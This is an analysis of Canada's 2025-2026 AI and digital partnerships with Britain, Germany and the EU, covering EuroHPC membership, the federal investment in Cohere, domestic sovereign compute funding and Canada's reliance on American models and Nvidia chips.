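On 9 December, Solomon signed a memorandum on digital government and the digital economy with Ian Murray, Britain's minister for digital government and data. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) presents it as a result of June's commitments, which included shared work on digital public infrastructure. According to the UK government's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services*, the two governments will share what has worked in using AI in public services, and exchange the digital tools and cloud designs that supported it. This is a small, sensible example of the cost-sharing that Carney recommended at Davos a month later.

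The ministers also repeated the June commitment to secure transatlantic communications based on quantum technology. The only step they could point to was a Canadian Space Agency call, open until 12 December, for expressions of interest in projects to prepare for a demonstration of quantum communications in orbit. Governments usually request expressions of interest before they decide what to fund, so a joint network was still far off.

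A British research council put £1.16 million into a UK–Canada semiconductor network, led from the University of Southampton, for staff exchanges, workshops and research on chip design, materials and packaging. The money mostly pays for researchers to work with one another, which is probably the right use of such a small sum.

Solomon said the supercomputing agreement that Edinburgh's EPCC and Canada's Digital Research Alliance had signed in November "unlocks world-class computing power", but it doesn't include any time on British machines. According to EPCC, the two organisations will compare how they allocate access, schedule jobs and protect sensitive data, and will run a knowledge exchange programme in 2026. That is useful to Canada, which is about to commission a large public supercomputer.

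### Germany

The agreement with Germany was less formal than a memorandum, although the press counted it among the December memoranda. Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, announced a "Digital Alliance" on 8 December in the Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025). They agreed to finalise a joint declaration on AI "in the coming months" and to name officials to draw up a work plan. They signed the declaration in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

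The many possible subjects for the declaration included building compute, AI safety, frontier models and the movement of skilled workers. The distinctive one was industrial and physical AI, meaning AI in factories, robots and other machines. Canadian researchers could help develop such systems, and German manufacturers could use them. The ministers also named digital sovereignty as a common interest, but did not specify what kind of control they meant.

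Plans for quantum technology were further along. The two countries agreed to open a joint call for proposals in January 2026, run by Canada's National Research Council and the German research ministry, for projects in quantum computing and sensing (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*, 2025). Few other commitments from the two days had both a date and named organisations to carry them out. In the same announcement, the ministers stressed the importance of "growing commercial champions", which is close to what Cohere's chief executive has asked of governments.

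### What became of the promises to Britain

In June 2025, Carney and Starmer promised a partnership agreement between their AI safety institutes. In December, the Canadian government wrote only that the institutes would "continue to collaborate". There is no public record of a new agreement until 13 October 2026, when both governments announced a renewed partnership during Solomon's visit to London. Telecompaper's *Canada, UK extend AI security partnership* identifies it as a renewal of the institutes' May 2024 partnership.

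According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the institutes will share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and on good practice in testing it, work on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The commitment on staff exchanges is weaker than in 2024, when ministers promised to "put measures in place" for secondments, according to ISED's text. Coordinated evaluations would be the most valuable part for Canada. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said afterwards that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

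The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* confirms that Canada joined the Alignment Project. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, explains that the Canadian institute would contribute "up to" $1 million through the research organisation CIFAR, specifically for Canadian research, so the money was not a transfer to Britain. In February 2026, CIFAR announced four projects at $165,000 each for one year, or $660,000 in all, with a possible second year. It also promised them specialised compute and expert support.

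*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four Canadian projects. Zhijing Jin in Toronto will use game theory to look for provable safety guarantees when several AI agents act together. At the University of Alberta, Bei Jiang will try to estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch, and Linglong Kong will study whether corrective training can be trusted to fix a model that misbehaves after release. Yonatan Kahn, also in Toronto, will test how models learn by using simulated physics data, where the right answer is known. The whole first round came to more than £27 million for over 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The Canadian projects are the clearest case of cooperation between the two institutes paying for identifiable research.

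The trade working group missed its December deadline. On 19 January 2026 the British trade minister, Chris Bryant, told Parliament that the group's report was still under discussion with Canada and would be ready "in due course"; asked in a second question when the prime ministers would receive it, he gave no date (Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Trade* (2026)). There is no public record of a finished report.

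Of all the British promises, the one on sovereign AI infrastructure has the fewest visible results. It was not among Bryant's listed priorities for 2026, which were rules of origin, critical minerals, carbon border measures, economic security and defence procurement. Carney's summary of a call with Starmer listed it among the subjects on which the group was making progress, but gave no example.

### Like-minded democracies, and one exception

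The Montréal partners easily fit Carney's description of like-minded democracies, and Virkkunen used almost the same words about Canada. The United States sent representatives to the meeting but signed no such agreement. Paul Samson, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, called this unusual. Solomon denied that Canada was "picking sides" between European regulation and the American approach. He described the agreements as a way to expand trade while moving "from reliance to resilience", and said he would welcome working more closely with Washington.

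Canada's AI safety institute has since added partners of the same kind through memoranda with Australia in March 2026 and South Korea in July, both before the British renewal (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026)). The Australian memorandum creates no legal duties, provides no funding and does not authorise the sharing of classified information, but it gives officials 180 days to write a joint work plan (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026)).

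Australia also belongs to a three-way technology partnership with Canada and India, which Carney announced with Anthony Albanese and Narendra Modi at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025. It mainly covers clean energy and supply chains for critical minerals, and on AI the three governments agreed only to examine its development and wide adoption. India is a democracy, but "like-minded" does not describe it well, since Canada had accused Indian agents of involvement in the killing of a Sikh activist in British Columbia in 2023, and the two countries had expelled each other's diplomats a year before the summit. For Carney, the partnership was part of repairing that relationship.

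The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, does not fit at all. Carney visited Abu Dhabi in the same week and secured a pledge of $70 billion in investment in Canada, with AI among the sectors. At Davos he justified such dealings in general by saying that Canada would engage broadly with the world as it is and let the depth of each relationship reflect Canada's values. As with China, this approach lets him do business with an autocracy while keeping AI research and safety work for democracies. That separation would be harder to maintain if Emirati money bought a controlling share of a Canadian data centre.

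## 2026: European supercomputers, the stake in Cohere and the limits of the strategy

In June 2025 Canada and the EU said they would link their supercomputers but did not name a machine. On 30 October 2026, at a summit in Montréal, Canada became the 39th participating state of EuroHPC, which gave Canadians the right to apply for time on its machines. The day before, Carney had committed up to $1.6 billion of federal money to buying shares in Cohere. EuroHPC membership grew out of the agreements with the EU, while the Cohere investment is a domestic decision that has since gained a German connection.

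### Canada joins EuroHPC

EuroHPC is a funding agency under EU law that buys supercomputers and invests in the research, software and skills they need. Its members include countries outside the EU, such as Britain. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that its network has 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 AI factories. When Britain joined, the network had eight supercomputers, according to UKRO's *UK Joins the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*.

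The best-known machine is JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany. It is Europe's first exascale computer, meaning it can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. In November 2026 it was among the ten most powerful systems in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. Canada had no computer in the top 100 in mid-2024, so access to these machines is an improvement for its researchers.

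Researchers, innovators and businesses in Canada can apply for time on JUPITER, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). They can also apply to use EuroHPC's other AI and quantum machines, and Canadian scientists can join its research projects (EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026)). But Canada has no guaranteed hours. EuroHPC allocates time through calls for applications, in which Canadians compete with applicants from 38 other countries. This suits a research group that needs a very large machine for a few months. It is much less useful to a company that must answer customers' requests around the clock, and most such companies will probably keep renting from cloud providers.

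Carney's office announced the membership without giving its cost. Canada presumably pays something, since EuroHPC pools national money with the EU's. Part of EuroHPC's budget comes from Horizon Europe, the research programme that Canada joined in 2024. That programme ends in 2027. In Montréal, the two sides agreed only to open negotiations on Canada's place in its successor. If those talks go badly, Canadians could lose access to some of EuroHPC's research funding even though Canada is a member.

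Solomon took some time to decide on the EU's offer. According to The Logic's *Canada’s supercomputer is for Canadian research and development first, says AI minister*, he was still weighing it when the competition to build Canada's own public machine had not yet opened. The Logic priced that machine at $700 million. The programme is now worth $890 million, but the government has yet to choose the university, non-profit or consortium that will lead it. Solomon told McLauchlan that the choice would come "early in the new year."

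Until the Canadian machine is running, JUPITER can fill part of the gap. After that, the two will serve different purposes. Ottawa will control a Canadian-owned computer on Canadian soil, while access to JUPITER depends on European rules and goodwill. Solomon also said that Canada would be open to making its supercomputer part of the European network. That would give Canada something to offer in return and create the link that the leaders described in 2025. But Europeans would then use some of the computing time that Canadian taxpayers had paid for, although Solomon had promised to put Canadian research first.

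### The other results of the Montréal summit

The item most likely to become binding law is the Digital Trade Agreement. In June 2025 the two sides had agreed only to work towards one. They opened negotiations on 5 March 2026 and concluded them at the summit, less than eight months later. The agreement is not yet signed or in force. According to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026), EU lawyers still have to check the text and translators have to put it into all the EU's languages before it goes to the member states and the European Parliament.

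The agreement covers electronic contracts, signatures and invoices, unsolicited commercial messages and consumer protection online. Its most important part for AI is a framework for moving data across the Atlantic, under which neither side may impose "unjustified restrictions". Stable rules would make planning easier for a company that has to move data between engineers in Toronto and customers in Berlin. The European Commission values trade in digitally delivered services between the EU and Canada at €19.8 billion in 2025, of which €11.2 billion was EU exports to Canada.

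However, the data rules may conflict with sovereign AI. A government that wants control over sensitive information may require companies to store it domestically, and a trade agreement of this kind is partly meant to limit such requirements. Canada and the EU's freedom to impose them will depend on which restrictions count as justified.

The two sides also said they would take the first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable. EUbusiness' *EU strengthens Canada digital partnership* reports that they had agreed in December 2025 to explore new routes, including in the Arctic. The Centre for International Governance Innovation estimates that roughly 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. A direct cable would let some traffic between Canada and Europe avoid that route, but it would not help with traffic between Canadian cities that passes through the United States.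 The two sides set no completion date or budget for the cable at the summit.

In one of two smaller results, Canada will contribute to Destination Earth, the European Commission's project to build a digital twin of the planet for predicting extreme weather. This follows up on the interest in such simulations that the ministers expressed in December. Canada and the EU also finished negotiating a competition agreement, which will help their authorities act together against companies that operate on both sides of the Atlantic. These include the large cloud companies, although neither side has presented the agreement as aimed at them.

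The leaders grouped all this under a new heading, the Alliance for the Future. In a joint statement, they promised to work together on the technologies behind AI, from "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure" to data and models. The phrase "trusted and sovereign" is no more precise than the 2025 wording.

Carney said that Canada was working to become the EU's first "associate member", in the deepest partnership possible "short of accession" (Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026)). No such status exists yet, and its terms are unsettled. The leaders' joint statement did not go as far. It refers to an "ever-closer association" short of full membership, which they plan to define by their 2027 summit (The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* (2026)). The New Union Post's *Canada's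 associate membership is a label for a new alliance* (2026) treats "associate member" as an informal name for closer ties. Before the summit, Smith (2026) found in *Digital trade and critical minerals emerge as key pieces* that defining associate membership had already given way to more immediate goals. Canada's EuroHPC membership does not depend on the outcome.

### Cohere becomes a Canadian-German company

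When Carney and Starmer named Cohere in their 2025 statement, the Toronto company had a federal grant for compute, and it signed two non-binding memoranda soon afterwards. In April 2026 it announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that, like Cohere, sells AI to governments and businesses wary of American suppliers. McLauchlan describes Cohere as "effectively acquiring" Aleph Alpha, though the deal is officially a merger.

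The deal makes sense because both companies were selling control over data to similar customers, and neither had as much money as the American developers. Together they can spread the cost of a model over public-sector customers in two countries, which applies Carney's argument about sharing costs to a company. The deal also gives the German government a reason to care whether Cohere survives. When Solomon visited Berlin in November 2026, he and Wildberger discussed their countries' recent announcements on supporting Cohere's growth after the merger, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026).

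The federal investment came on 29 October. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes it as a commercial investment alongside Nvidia, the Canadian telecoms company Bell and Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl. The whole round is worth $7 billion, according to Stan's *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (2026), so Ottawa is supplying at most a little under a quarter of it. Its maximum contribution is nearly seven times the $240 million the government committed to Cohere's compute project in 2025.

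In return, Cohere has promised to:

- add 1,000 or more technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- put a minimum of $1.7 billion into more Canadian compute by the same date;
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters;
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates;
- continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The government will pay in stages, with regular reports on Cohere's progress. Ottawa can presumably withhold later payments if the company falls short, so these conditions have more force than anything in the memoranda. After the last instalment, the government will have only its rights as a shareholder and whatever the contract provides.

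The headquarters condition addresses one risk of backing a single champion, that an American company will buy it. A buyer could still take a majority of the shares and leave the head office in Toronto, unless Ottawa has an unannounced veto. The infrastructure condition concerns location and does not require Canadian ownership, so Cohere could again rent from CoreWeave or another American company.

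Carney said that it is "in all our interests for Cohere to succeed", and the Canadian government now has a direct financial interest in that success. This complicates its position, because it owns or will own part of a company that it also buys from and whose products its safety institute helps to test. A department that prefers a competitor's model will be passing over a company in which public money is invested. Such conflicts are not unusual when governments own shares in companies, but the British government, which has only a memorandum with Cohere, is freer to change its mind.

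### Compute at home

Ottawa has also put more money into the domestic side of the strategy. It released a new national AI strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. In November Solomon used it to add $700 million to the AI Compute Access Fund, bringing the total to $1 billion. The fund will now pay a larger share of the bill when a company uses compute that Canadians own and run. Stan reports that its first phase had by then awarded more than $118 million to 89 companies. The higher subsidy is a sensible use of public money if Canadian providers charge somewhat more than the hyperscalers, because it pays the difference directly and gives those providers customers.

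In the 2026 budget, released on 5 November, the government makes a bigger promise, to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute. It plans to do this mostly through guarantees. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) explains that a developer needs long-term customers before a bank will lend it the money for a data centre. The developer therefore prefers a large foreign company with a strong credit rating to a small Canadian one that may not exist in five years. Under an offtake agreement, a buyer commits in advance to buying a fixed amount of computing, and under a backstop, the government covers the loss if the buyer fails. The state can use these arrangements to make a group of start-ups look like one reliable customer.

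Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the original $2 billion programme, called the target reasonable but thought 500 megawatts might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Officials are still working out the details, presumably including whether a foreign-owned data centre in Canada can count.

### Other partners and AI safety

Germany has become Canada's closest partner in Europe on AI. At the German government's Digital Summit in November 2026, Solomon spoke in a session on cooperation among "tech middle powers", and Wildberger described their shared approach as "sovereignty through partnership". On the same trip, Solomon met ministers from France and the Netherlands, as well as Switzerland's federal chancellor. He also met with the software company SAP and Schwarz Group's technology arm. Canada had already signed a joint statement on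 quantum science with France in May (Government of Canada (2026)). These meetings fit the idea of variable geometry, since Canada works with each country on the subjects where both have something to exchange, and Switzerland can take part without being in the EU.

The most concrete new step on safety is that Canada and Germany both announced investments in LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montréal to develop AI systems that are safe by design. LawZero tries to build models that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own, and hopes to use them to check the actions of less trustworthy systems. The research also takes place outside the large American companies, which appeals to two governments worried about dependence. Canada still has no AI law, but McLauchlan reported at the time of the summit that officials were considering a regulatory body for AI.

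### The case for the strategy

The best evidence for Carney's approach came from Washington, where the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market from 12 June to 1 July 2026. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis in October concluded that the United States now has a licensing system for advanced models in practice, although the president disclaimed one in his order on the subject.

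After June, a hospital or bank that depended on one of those models knew it could lose access for nearly three weeks because of a decision in which Canada had no part, even if the US government was not hostile to Canada.

Canada's measures offer uneven protection against a repeat. Time on JUPITER would not have helped the hospital, because EuroHPC's machines are mainly for research and development and are not backups for commercial services. A Cohere model would have helped, at least if the hospital was running it on its own servers. It would probably have been weaker than the model it replaced, as Cohere does not compete with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to build the strongest ones. That may not matter much for summarising records or answering routine questions, but it would for the hardest work.

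This suggests a cheaper form of insurance than moving everything to a Canadian supplier. An organisation can use the best American model from day to day and keep a tested Cohere installation in reserve. Canada would then need Cohere to stay in business and be good enough to serve as a backup. That goal is more attainable than catching up, and it is close to Brookings' standard of technological agency without parity. But a company that sells mainly backups will earn less than one whose models people use every day, and so far Canadian taxpayers and private investors have had to make up the difference.

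### Scale and the dependence on Nvidia

Canada's original compute programme, the $700 million for the access fund and the full possible investment in Cohere total about $4.3 billion, a third of the $13 billion that the American company Meta is putting into its Alberta data centre.

Electricity gives a rough comparison of the facilities. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in operation, has 946 megawatts of power capacity for its computers. JUPITER draws less than 20 megawatts.

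| Site or plan | Power | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | Under 20 MW | Running; open to applicants from 39 countries |
| All AI data centres in Canada | About 300 MW | Boston Consulting Group's estimate of available capacity |
| Federal pledge of sovereign compute | 500 MW | Promised in the 2026 budget |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | Running |
| Bell's data centre, Saskatchewan | 1,200 MW | Planned |

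The figures are not strictly comparable, because newer chips do more work per watt and some totals may include cooling, but adjusting for these differences would not close a gap of about fifty to one. One American site has roughly three times the AI capacity of all of Canada. Loupia (2026) likewise writes in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that Canada and Europe together still lag behind the giant American centres, even with the EuroHPC agreement. Solomon described EuroHPC as "a compute power no one can build alone", which is true of most middle powers, but several American companies have built far more on their own.

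How much this matters depends on what Canada wants the compute for. Canada can't use these machines to train a model that rivals the best American ones. It needs far less compute to train smaller models, adapt existing ones, run them for public services and do university research, and being able to do these things gives it some choice if a foreign supplier withdraws. Lametti's wish to avoid relying on American hyperscalers implies that Canada will pay more for some of its compute. That is a reasonable price for defence, health records and the core of government. It is harder to justify for an ordinary business, which bears the extra cost itself unless Ottawa subsidises it, while its competitors can buy the cheaper service.

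Ottawa appears to welcome American capacity. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta were among 23 signatories of a federal pledge that their data centres in Canada would not raise power prices or waste water, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*. Solomon has said he is keen to attract more such investment. Ottawa can want both American and non-American capacity without contradiction, but the two compete for the same grid connections and scarce equipment. Ali Asaria of the Canadian start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price."

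Nvidia is the harder problem because money alone will not solve it. It has invested in Cohere and makes the chips that most large AI models run on, including about 24,000 in JUPITER. Much of the $1.7 billion that Cohere has promised to spend on infrastructure will therefore probably go to one of its own shareholders. Nvidia's stake gives it a reason to want Cohere to do well, and perhaps to supply it on time. But Nvidia is an American company, and the department that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models also decides which advanced chips may leave the country.

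A US order blocking chip exports would disrupt AI use more slowly than one blocking access to a model. Machines already in Canada or Germany would keep running, and it would take a few years for them to age and fall well behind faster ones. Carney's agreements give Canada more places to run AI and one more company to buy it from, but none of them yet provides a source of advanced chips outside Washington's control.
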